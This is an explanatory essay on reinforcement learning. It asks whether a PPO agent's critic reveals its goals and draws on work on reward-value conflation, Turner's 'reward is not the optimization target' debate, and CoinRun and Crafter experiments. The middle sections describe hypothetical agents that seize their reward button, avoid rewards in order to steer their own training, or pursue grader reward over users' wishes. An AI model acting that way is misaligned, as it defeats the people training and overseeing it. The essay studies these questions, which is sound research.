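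Values can contain a surprising amount of recoverable information about something else, namely how the world works. In a maze that pays only at the exit, the optimal value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the distance to the exit, so two squares at the same distance have the same value. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked what happens when an agent learns action values for many goals at once. Each goal supplies one more equation:

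Q(s, a, g) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The unknowns are the probabilities P that action a in state s leads to each s′. They proved that in a finite environment with chance events, as many goals as there are states almost always determine these probabilities uniquely. Without chance events, a single goal is enough for almost any choice of reward, though the all-or-nothing reward in the maze can be an exception.

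Their experiments gave better results than the theory guaranteed. They trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. Its action values were only roughly right, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the model they extracted of the arm's motion had an error of 0.00012. Planning inside that model produced near-optimal policies for reaching target speeds, which the agent had never trained on.

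This result does not show that a goal can be read from a critic, because Letcher and colleagues supply the rewards and the policy and solve for the environment, whereas someone looking for a goal has to solve for the rewards. In another experiment, they trained one agent to drive a car to given positions on a hill and a second agent to reach given speeds. The models they extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, even though the agents had different goals.

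### What a trained critic tracks

All of this assumes an exact critic. In practice the output V̂(s) differs from V^π(s), and some of the differences are systematic.

A critic lags behind a changing policy, though usually not by much in PPO. Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, makes the lag longer by design. It stores states and value targets over 32 rounds of policy updates, then trains its value outputs again on all of them. Right after that step, the estimate reflects a mix of recent policies, some less skilled than the current one.

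The agent may not be the only one acting. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studies agents with a backup controller that takes over near danger and hands control back afterward. A critic that learns from those stretches computes its targets from the backup's actions, so it can assign a dangerous state a high value because the backup, rather than the agent's own policy, reliably rescues the agent. On a simulated running robot, the version that learned its values this way performed worse than all the others.

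Training may also add terms to the reward. Some methods pay the agent for keeping its choices random, and the payment then becomes part of the value. In the formulation that Skalse and colleagues use, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = α × log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where α sets the size of the payment. If a single route leads to a coin worth 10, the value is 10. If two equally good routes lead there and α is 1, the value is 10 + log 2, or about 10.7. An observer might think that this agent likes junctions. The values that Chen and colleagues recover include a related term, a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Standard PPO puts its randomness bonus into the actor's training objective and leaves the reward alone, so the bonus affects the critic only indirectly, by making the policy less predictable.

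The value head's forecasts can also simply be wrong. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares predicted and actual values at the start of training levels in 16 games, including CoinRun. When the algorithm delayed the critic's updates, the predictions were too low early in training but reached the true values in most games by the end. Two other variants were still biased after 25 million steps. Some bias is unsurprising in one of them, because its critic used a discount of 0.995 instead of PPO's standard 0.999. For a coin worth 10 that is a hundred steps away, this lowers the discounted value from about 9 to about 6.

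Both biased variants still beat the method they modified, with training scores of about 147 against 137, on a scale where PPO gets 100. The critic is used in training to help the actor improve, and a somewhat inaccurate forecast can help more than a more accurate one. A capable agent therefore doesn't necessarily have a well-calibrated value head. The PPO agents in the same experiments also trained on normalized rewards, so a raw output of 5 from one of them need not mean half a coin's reward.

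These corrections add to the things that a high or low output could reflect, and none of them brings the output closer to being a record of goals.

### When value passes for reward

Confusing value with reward does the most damage when someone trains an agent on the mistaken reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this for rewards that an AI system learns from people. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only the choice could wrongly conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake.

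They define conflation as a blend. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

where r is what the person really wants and V* is the optimal value. At β = 0 the learned reward is correct, and at β = 1 it is simply the value function.

The damage shows up in an environment with only three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, which takes it to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves. The worst policy reaches the stepping stone and stays there, for an average reward of −1 per step.

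If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, the best policy earns about 0.97 per step. With the common state's value set to 0, the goal has a value of about 99, and the stepping stone, which is one move from the payoff, has a value of about 97. If the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% value, the stepping stone's learned reward is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9. An agent that stays there collects 3.9 per step in learned reward, while an agent that keeps pursuing the goal averages about 1, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Training on the learned reward therefore produces the worst possible policy. With these numbers, any conflation above roughly 2% has this effect.

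Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, however small the degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst outcome. They attribute this sensitivity to the fact that the agent can't return often to the high-reward state but can linger in a state with high value and low reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave richer environments for later work.

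Reward and value are easily conflated when people compare short clips of behavior. A person may prefer a clip because of where it ends and what could follow, but the standard learning method models the preference as depending only on the reward inside the clip. If the clips are single steps from the same starting state, and people judge them by the reward in the clip plus the value of the final state, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

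Something like this seems to have happened in 2018 experiments that trained Atari agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent paced under a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps a patient practicing going one minute without handwashing, because curing the patient would end the reward.

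Potential-based shaping avoids this problem even when it uses the same numbers. Suppose the designers make V* the potential Φ. Without discounting, an agent that stays on the stepping stone gets an extra Φ − Φ = 0 per step. If they give V* itself as reward, the agent receives it again at every step it stays. Ng and colleagues had already traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that were not differences in potential.

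Marklund and colleagues do not discuss value heads, so applying their result here is an inference. It is an imperfect one because their theorem concerns the optimal value, whereas a critic estimates the value of the current policy. But anyone who treats a critic's output as a description of its agent's goal has, in Marklund and colleagues' terms, set β close to 1. Suppose an engineer did this in the saw game by using the critic's output as the reward for a second agent. The ground just past the saw has a value of 10, so the second agent could stand there and collect 10 at every step. Because touching the coin would end the round, the second agent would learn to clear the saw and stop just short of the coin.

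## The view that goals must be sought in the policy

If a PPO agent's value head only forecasts reward, the agent's goal must show up elsewhere, most obviously in the policy, which chooses the actions. The third view holds that a trained agent's goal, if it has one, shows in how it acts, including how it would act in situations it has not yet met. On this view, reward, value and advantage have no special standing as evidence of a goal, despite their names. An agent that clears the saw, runs past the coin on its ledge and stops at the right-hand wall would count as pursuing the wall, whatever its value head outputs on the way.

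### What reward does to a network

The best-known argument for looking for goals in the policy is AI safety researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience. These methods include PPO and the older REINFORCE, which in its basic form uses observed returns and no critic.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A trash-collecting robot that was a reward optimizer would press its own reward button if it could, and leave the trash on the floor. Turner thinks training on reward generally won't produce such agents because of how reward works mechanically, though many people expect it to once agents are smart enough.

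Suppose a person presses the button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The training algorithm then makes the robot's recent actions more probable in similar situations. Because the network was processing the trash, the gripper and the can at the time, the update strengthens the computations that recognize trash and grab it. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but no past update has strengthened a computation that aims at the button, so the robot has no motive to seize it. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds much less like something an agent would want.

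Turner responds to the suggestion that the robot might have been thinking "putting trash away leads to reward" from early on, and that training strengthened that thought. He says that if the room is blue, the robot might equally have been thinking that putting trash away leads to a blue wall, and he asks why anyone would single out either thought.

A more common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but points out that it selects just as strongly for whatever correlates with reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In the coin game, it also selects for reaching the right-hand end, as long as the coin always lies there. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people don't care mainly about that.

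Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores far more than a real one would. Turner remarks that an algorithm with such a guarantee could force its user to become a drug addict, which parallels the heroin example in the exchange with Herd.

This argument supports a weaker claim than the essay's title makes. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) states the narrower claim that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. That claim is enough for the question about value heads.

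Turner's essay does not address that question, so what follows is an inference. If a policy need not pursue the reward that trained it, it also need not pursue the value head's predictions of that reward. Those predictions could set the policy's goals only if the reward did, and Turner argues that the reward does not.

### Raspberries and blueberries

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, because reward never matches task completion perfectly. Training should therefore favor that policy over time. He also thought humans were weak evidence, since much happens in human brains besides reinforcement learning.

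Turner replied with the example of an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and can predict how training will change it. A maze contains a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. The agent predicts that if it gets the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. Training uses only what the agent experiences, so no update pushes it toward blueberries.

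Jacob Cannell, a commenter, found this combination bizarre, since an agent that can predict the update can also predict the larger reward, and would go for the blueberry. Turner answered that he was giving one sufficient condition for avoiding the reward, and that he was not sure when it would hold. Byrnes defended a softer claim, that the agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward, and compared its caution to avoiding addictive drugs. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an agent can avoid one big temptation this way, but not a reward that always differs slightly from the task, as when the agent can almost always please a human rater a little more.

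Christiano's objection is serious for systems that understand how people train them, but much weaker for a network that plays a platform game and has probably never represented reward. It is harder to assess for language models. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. In 2025 he added that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining could make thoughts about reward available from the start.

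But even if Christiano is right, an agent that pursues reward does so through its policy, not its value head, and the way to find out whether it does is to make it choose between reward and something else. OpenAI has set up such a choice for language models by training a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop, while another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers ordinary for-loops. The model can't satisfy both, so the code it writes is evidence of which one it follows.

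Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, thought the title blurred the distinction between the target of the learning algorithm and the target of the policy it produces. He noted that biologists are right to say evolution optimizes for genetic fitness, even though humans don't aim at it. In these terms, the critic is part of the algorithm and helps it raise the policy's reward, which is a separate matter from what the policy has come to aim at.

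### A wrong critic can teach the right lesson

Herd would reply that the actor's aims come from the critic, because the critic trained the actor. The mathematics contradicts this for at least one kind of error.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, state the standard theorem behind these methods:

∇J = E[Q^π(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

J is the policy's expected return, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise it. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable. So ∇J weights each action's direction by its action value.

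An actor-critic method first subtracts a baseline b(s), usually the critic's estimate for the state. This changes the average push in state s by

−b(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) × ∇ log π(a | s) = −b(s) × ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = −b(s) × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A baseline that depends only on the state therefore doesn't change the expected policy gradient, however inaccurate the baseline is.

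The saw game shows the cancellation in numbers. The agent still jumps half the time, and jumping and running have action values of 9 and 4. Let a single weight control the odds of jumping, so that ∇ log π is +0.5 for a jump and −0.5 for a run. The average push toward jumping is

0.5 × 0.5 × (9 − b) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × (4 − b) = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25

A perfect critic gives b = 6.5, while a broken one might give −50. Someone who read −50 as a preference would conclude that the agent wants to avoid the saw, but the actor's average update is the same with either value.

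The broken critic does make learning noisier. If the actor learns from whole returns of 10 or 0, the standard deviation of a single push is about 2 with the accurate critic and about 28 with the broken one. PPO also complicates the result slightly, because the cancellation is exact only for the first update on each batch. After that, the limit on probability changes depends on the sign of the advantage, which a bad baseline can flip. If the actor and critic share a network, training the critic also changes layers that the actor uses.

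### When the critic's errors reach the actor

The cancellation applies only to the estimate for the state in which the agent acts. The TD error also uses V̂(s′), the critic's estimate for the next state. The next state depends on the action, so errors in V̂(s′) do not cancel.

Suppose the actor learns from one-step TD errors and the critic outputs −4 for the ground past the saw, where the true value is 10. Clearing the saw then gives a target of −4, and hitting it gives a target of 0. Jumping clears the saw nine times in ten, so its average target is −3.6. Running clears it four times in ten, so its average target is −1.6. The actor learns to run because running hits the saw more often.

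If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the error adds γe(s′) − e(s) to the one-step advantage, which is the form of a shaping reward. Shaping is harmless because its terms cancel over the rest of the round, but a one-step advantage includes only the first term, so this cancellation does not occur.

The setting λ determines how much of the critic's bias enters the advantage estimate. At λ = 1, the advantage is the full observed return minus V̂(s), which serves only as a baseline and adds no bias. At 0.95, a common choice, some bias remains. If the agent passes through ten states between clearing the saw and touching the coin, and the critic outputs 2 in each of them, the target for a successful jump is about 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 instead of 10.

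Herd is therefore partly right about training. A critic that overestimates a state's value will, for a while, train the actor to go there. The error usually shrinks as the agent visits the state and receives the actual reward, but the actor may keep some of that tendency.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of such an influence. They trained PPO and two related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents whose actor and critic have separate ones. A representation here is the set of internal features that the network computes from the screen. They measured mutual information, or how much one can learn about a quantity from those features. For PPO, separation changed it as follows:

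| What the features reveal | Actor, change from shared | Critic, change from shared |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features specialize in what to do, and the critic's specialize in where the agent is and what will follow. Oddly, value information in the actor rose by 37%, though nothing in its training requires this. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the data. The critic had biased the policy toward situations whose screens contain more information about value, and the actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as before. They attribute the bias to the critic's role as a baseline. The bootstrapped part of the advantage seems a likelier cause, since a pure baseline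 has no effect on the average update. The bias generally made the agents perform worse.

The paper's theoretical example shows why the actor and critic come to differ. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Accepting a defective part ends the round early. An ideal actor needs only to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. An ideal critic needs to predict the remaining reward, which depends on how many parts are left. It can ignore whether the current part is defective, because a perfect agent will earn the same reward either way. A policy given only the critic's features would do best to reject every part.

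The critic here discards the one fact that every decision depends on, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find the agent's goal there. The measurements don't locate the goal in the actor either, because they show only what information is present, and a network can contain information that it never uses.

### Value in learning and value in acting

Fox and Loewenstein, who study the brain, may seem to be defending the critic. Some of their colleagues prefer policy-gradient models of animal behavior because these models appear not to use value, and because evidence that brains represent value is weaker than scientists once thought. Fox and Loewenstein reply that policy-gradient methods do use value. The theorem above contains an action value, which REINFORCE replaces with the observed return, a one-sample estimate of it.

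Immediate reward can't replace the value estimate. Jumping over a saw earns no immediate reward, so an actor that learned only from immediate reward would never learn to jump. Bandit problems are an exception, because each choice is rewarded at once and doesn't affect later situations. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of bandits in behavioral experiments has misled people. They describe the values in REINFORCE as "volatile", because the agent uses them for an update and does not keep them.

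None of this conflicts with the third view, because Fox and Loewenstein agree that the policy does not use these values to choose actions. They insist, however, that an agent is the whole algorithm, including the parts that update the policy. That is reasonable for an animal, which never stops learning, but a PPO agent that has finished training is only a network. An AI system that kept learning during use would be more like an animal, and its critic's errors could change its later behavior.

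### Values in how an agent divides the world

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz also doubts that reward or value estimates reveal an agent's values, but she doesn't look for them in behavior instead. She argues that for humans and similar agents, some values lie in how they divide up possibilities before they evaluate anything.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that separating meat from dairy matters, but when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly holds her old values, even though her explicit evaluations have changed.

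Aronowitz grants that categories merely reflect values stored elsewhere when a designer picks the most useful ones for an artificial agent with a fixed reward, such as a robot that has to escape from hedge mazes. The reward then explains the categories completely. In people, categories also come from language, culture and personal history. French speakers, for example, are more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving object changes direction. Updating all of a person's categories whenever a value changes would also take a lot of effort. Aronowitz's stronger conclusion, that such categories are part of valuing and not just a cause of behavior, is debatable, because one could describe Masha as having an old habit of thought and no leftover value.

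Trained networks fall somewhere between Masha and the maze robot. Their features depend on both the reward and the levels they saw in training. If the coin always lay against the right-hand wall, a network could learn a single feature for "coin at the wall". Applying Aronowitz's idea to this case is an inference, but it suggests that the proxy goal might lie in the network's failure to distinguish the coin from the wall, which no score attached to the combined feature would reveal.

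### What an inside reading could add

If an agent's goals are only what its behavior reveals, then reading them from inside the network seems pointless, because any reading that disagrees with the behavior is wrong and the rest are redundant.

An agent's behavior so far can be consistent with more than one goal. The coin-seeking and wall-seeking agents described earlier make identical moves in training but would act differently if the coin were moved, and their weights already determine how. Examining the policy's internals could reveal this difference in advance, which would be very useful when a situation that would reveal the goal is too dangerous to test.

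Turner's argument is compatible with such readings. It concerns the computations that reward builds into a network, such as those for recognizing trash and seeking it out, and researchers can look for these directly. It rules out treating an output as the agent's goal merely because of its name or training target. A reading of the network's internals should be accepted only if it predicts behavior that nobody has yet observed. The best evidence comes from altering the internal quantity and checking whether the agent's actions change accordingly. A feature in the actor's layers could pass this test, but the value head of a trained PPO agent can't, because nothing downstream uses its output.

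The value head's output can still predict behavior without causing it. If the value head and the actor share layers that respond strongly to the right-hand wall and hardly at all to a coin on a ledge, those layers will affect both outputs. A value estimate that hardly changes when the coin is moved would then be evidence about the actor. That evidence would be weaker if the two were separate networks.

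## Does the policy seek the states its critic rates highest?

If a value head's estimates reflect an agent's goal, the agent should head for the states with the highest estimates and stay in them when it can. If the value head only forecasts reward, a high estimate gives no reason to expect the agent to stay. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose value estimate peaked in one place, but the agent went on to another.

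### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which ended the round. The actor and critic shared most of one network, which received a single frame at a time and had no memory. The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

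An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent's small lead came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level they illustrate, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

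A little variety in where the coin appears during training greatly reduces this failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues, who replicated the original failure, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

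### Where the value estimate peaks

Langosco and colleagues asked whether the actor's mistake came from accurately following a faulty critic, from poorly following a sound one, or from failures in both.

To find out, they ran the critic on 950 images from four stages of a level: the beginning, the middle, the end and the area past the end. Some images showed a coin and some did not. The average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. (This agent, too, trained on rescaled rewards, so only comparisons between these outputs mean much.)

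They also mapped which pixels the value estimate was most sensitive to, and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. The direction of an effect was often hard to interpret, with saws sometimes appearing to raise the value, so they relied only on its size. They allow that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

In the next experiment, the agent could walk through the end wall into an area it had never entered in training. In a typical round, the value estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right. It went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If it had a 3% chance of stopping there each time, it would have had only about a 3% chance of going through all 114 times.

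Langosco and colleagues reason that an actor consistent with its critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. They infer that the critic had learned the proxy goal of getting to the wall, while the actor had learned the proxy goal of moving right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because, on their account, the critic had learned an unreliable stand-in for the coin and the actor had learned an unreliable stand-in for the critic's goal.

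In an ordinary level, an agent that moves right and an agent that looks for a tall wall end up in the same place. Making the wall permeable distinguishes them. The actor walked through the wall every time, which an agent looking for it would have had no reason to do.

### Why a peak need not be a place to stay

The forecast view explains the peak without assuming that the critic has a goal. In training, an agent that reached the wall was about to touch the coin. The critic's targets were therefore highest at the wall, and a network fitted to those targets will output its highest values there. The critic had no targets for the far side of the wall, so its lower output there is an extrapolation and is not evidence that the agent would rather be at the wall.

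In training, the right action in the highest-valued state was to leave it at once by stepping onto the coin. An agent that lingered next to the coin would have earned nothing while it waited. In the test, the agent still moves right from the highest-valued state, as training rewarded it for doing, and it goes through because there is no coin to end the round and no solid wall to block it.

The expectation that the agent should stay fits a planning agent, but a PPO critic could have held this one at the wall only through further training. Suppose the estimate is 10 at the wall and 4 beyond it. Walking through then gives a TD error of

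0.999 × 4 − 10 ≈ −6

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent without training it further. If they had continued training with permeable walls, the critic's estimates would at first have made the actor less likely to go through them. After enough rounds without a reward, the estimate at the wall would have fallen toward zero and this effect would have faded.

To separate the two readings, researchers could freeze the actor and the layers it shares with the critic, then retrain only the value output on levels with moved coins and permeable walls. If the value output is a forecast, the peak at the wall should shrink or vanish, because this agent usually earns nothing after it gets there. Reading the original peak as the agent's goal would then imply that the agent had lost that goal while still acting exactly as before.

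The forecast view explains the location of the peak better than its height. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin 35 steps away is worth 0.999³⁵, or about 97%, of a coin within reach, so delay alone would make an accurate estimate only about 3% lower at the start of such a level than at the end. A much larger rise would be accurate only if the agent often died on the way. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* failed in only about 1 level in 200, though it trained for ten times as many steps as Langosco and colleagues' agent. If their agent was anywhere near as reliable, its critic's estimates were probably too low early in the level, even in states much like those it had trained on.

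### Two ways of ignoring a coin

The finding that a visible coin makes no difference to the value estimate covers two situations, which have different implications for how well the critic forecasts the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues do not separate them, so the following is an analysis of their result, not one of their findings.

In one situation, a coin appears in the middle of a level. If the policy ignores coins, the extra coin changes the agent's prospects little, and an accurate forecast should rise little. How little depends on what else the agent can expect. The critic learned on levels that always had a coin at the end. Suppose the agent reaches the end nine times in ten, so that its value in mid-level is 9 before any extra coin appears. Suppose also that it bumps into the extra coin 60% of the time, roughly the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured for random coins,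 and otherwise carries on as before. Its value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6

An agent that pursued the extra coin and always got it would have a value of 10. That is only 0.4 more than the value for an agent that ignores coins, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy average. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a real network whose estimate also had little room to rise. When the network briefly mistook a background shape for a coin, its estimated chance of success rose only from 95% to 98%.

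The test levels, by contrast, usually have no coin at the end. A critic retrained on them would probably learn to react to a coin in mid-level even if the actor kept ignoring coins, because hitting a coin by accident gives the same reward as reaching one on purpose. So a critic that responds to coins would not show that the agent wants them either.

The other situation is the end of the level with the coin missing. Here an accurate forecast should fall almost to zero, because Armstrong and colleagues' agent was stuck jumping at the wall and was not going to go back for the coin, even with up to 1,000 steps before the round ended. The critic's estimate was about as high without the coin as with it, so it was badly wrong as a forecast. The mistake is easy to explain, because the end of the level always had a coin in training, and a critic could rely on the wall alone and still be accurate there.

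| Where the agent is | Did training include this? | Accurate forecast for this agent | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, extra coin in view | No | Slightly higher than without it | No discernible change |
| End, coin present | Yes | Near the maximum | High |
| End, coin missing | No | Near zero | About as high as with the coin |
| Past the wall, coin left behind | No | Near zero | Lower than at the end |

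The flat response in mid-level is roughly what a good forecaster would produce for an agent that ignores the coin. The flat response at the end is a forecasting error that shows which feature of the screen the critic relies on, but neither response shows that the agent values the wall.

### Whether the network registers the coin

Before the 950-image study, members of the same team examined a CoinRun agent's network more directly. Using the published agent and tools from *Understanding RL Vision*, they applied attribution, which estimates how much each feature the network detects raises or lowers the value estimate. Coins raised the estimate on ordinary levels but generally did not on levels where they had been moved. On those levels, the analysis also no longer found a single feature that detected coins wherever they were. The agent also ran past coins that were not at the end of the level.

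Jacob Hilton, who worked on *Understanding RL Vision*, had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. He was more cautious about the attribution results. The agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from a later version. The original shows the agent's velocity in two gray squares in the corner of the screen, which the later version omits. The test frames were therefore less familiar to the network than the team had realized, and the change in attribution might not be due to the coin's position.

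Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the modified levels both to select the most important features and to measure their contributions. A coin feature could have affected the value estimate but been too weak to be selected. He suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on modified ones. If the coin really did contribute less, he guessed that this was partly because the early layers detected it less strongly and partly because the later layers made less use of it. He also cautioned that the example images the team used to label features are the most extreme cases, so a feature that gives coins only a small weight can still have coins in most of its examples.

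The 950-image comparison avoids the problem with the two versions because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested that agent on the later version. It also avoids the selection problem because it uses the value output directly. But an average output can't show whether the network failed to detect the coin or detected it but didn't use it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found evidence that another CoinRun agent trained with PPO had no internal representation of the coin. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert that could get misplaced coins. When this second policy could see the screen, it handed over 11.4% of the time with a coin in view and never without one. When it had only the agent's internal features, it handed over 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4%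 of the time without one. It then tended to hand over near ledges, where coins often lay, which is sensible for a policy that can't tell where the coin is.

The same agent was most often uncertain about its next action at the right-hand wall when no coin was there, and it was rarely uncertain when it met a coin in mid-level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realized the coin was missing. A simpler explanation fits better with their own finding about its features. In training, the round ended at the coin, so being at the wall with the round still going was unfamiliar in itself.

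These features belong to the agent's policy, so they are relevant to a critic only if it shares them, as it does in Langosco and colleagues' agent. If the shared layers there also fail to represent the coin, the policy and the critic are both insensitive to it because the network doesn't detect it, not because of a preference. But an agent that detects coins may still not pursue them. The agent from *Understanding RL Vision* had a feature for coins and ran past them anyway.

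### How much of the two-goal account survives

The claim that the actor learned to move right is about behavior and holds on all three views. The movement is also the kind of evidence that someone looking for goals in the policy would want, since the permeable wall made two candidate goals predict different movements. However, the actor had no more experience of the far side of the wall than the critic did, so its continued movement to the right could be a habit that nothing interrupted. Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directed behavior might help decide this, but they ran it only in a small grid world.

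More recent work gives a better idea of how much behavioral evidence a claim about goals can rest on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 rounds per pair. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency. Brown and Young inferred these preferences entirely from the agents' behavior, without using a value head.

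The claim that the critic has a goal of its own depends much more on which view one takes. If value estimates are wants, this agent wanted to be at the wall but walked away from it all 114 times. A defender of the claim would have to say that these wants had no effect on what the agent did. Herd and Byrnes need not say this, because their case rests on agents that use their value estimates to choose actions. A planning agent with the same estimates would probably have stopped at the wall. The experiment therefore does not refute their view of planning agents, but it shows that treating a PPO agent's value head in the same way can predict its movements very badly.

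On the forecast view, Langosco and colleagues are right that the critic relied on the wall and that it failed to generalize, because it predicted reward where none was coming. But the view also implies that the wall was a predictive cue rather than a "proxy goal", and that the actor was not inconsistent when it left the place where the critic predicted the most reward.

Langosco and colleagues also conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. They may be right, but the difference in training targets could be enough to explain the result. In CoinRun, moving right is usually a good action wherever the agent is, so the actor often doesn't need information about how far the agent has gone. The wall is more useful to the critic because it reliably indicates that the reward is close. Garcin and colleagues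 measured this kind of specialization in separate networks. A shared network leaves less room for it, but the two outputs can still weight the same features differently.

Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor can misgeneralize even when its critic has learned the true value function, and this holds on every view. Running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin on the training levels, so better forecasts there would not have taught this agent to turn back for the coin.

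## Does a low value mean dislike, or little reward left to earn?

The CoinRun agent walked away from the place where its value estimate was highest. Anyone who interprets a high estimate as a sign of wanting will probably interpret a low one as a sign of dislike, or even misery. Crafter, a small survival game, is a good test of this interpretation because an agent's estimates there fall toward zero as it plays, and it often ends the game by walking into lava. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied such an agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* and suggested calling states with a negative value estimate "depressed states".

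### A game with a fixed amount to earn

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, to test many abilities at once. Every round takes place on a new map. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights monsters. There are 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Mining a diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, coal, wood, a table and a furnace.

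The agent earns 1 the first time it completes each achievement in a round and nothing for repeating it. It loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained, up to a maximum health of nine. Health falls when food, water or energy runs out, or when a monster attacks. The round ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps. The agent can earn at most 22, and each achievement it completes leaves less reward to earn.

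Naderi and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Craftax-Classic, a from-scratch rewrite of Crafter that runs much faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The agent has no memory. It receives the nearby map squares, its inventory and its levels of health, food, water and energy, but no list of completed achievements. After 10 billion training steps, it made an iron pickaxe in about 97% of rounds. The researchers froze this version and recorded 10,000 new rounds, with a median length of 632 steps. The agent mined a diamond in 35.0% of them.

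### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what the value estimate depends on, the researchers made versions of a recorded state that differed in only one thing and ran the critic on each. For each kind of change, they wrote down how someone who knows the rules would rank the versions, then counted how often the critic's outputs matched that ranking.

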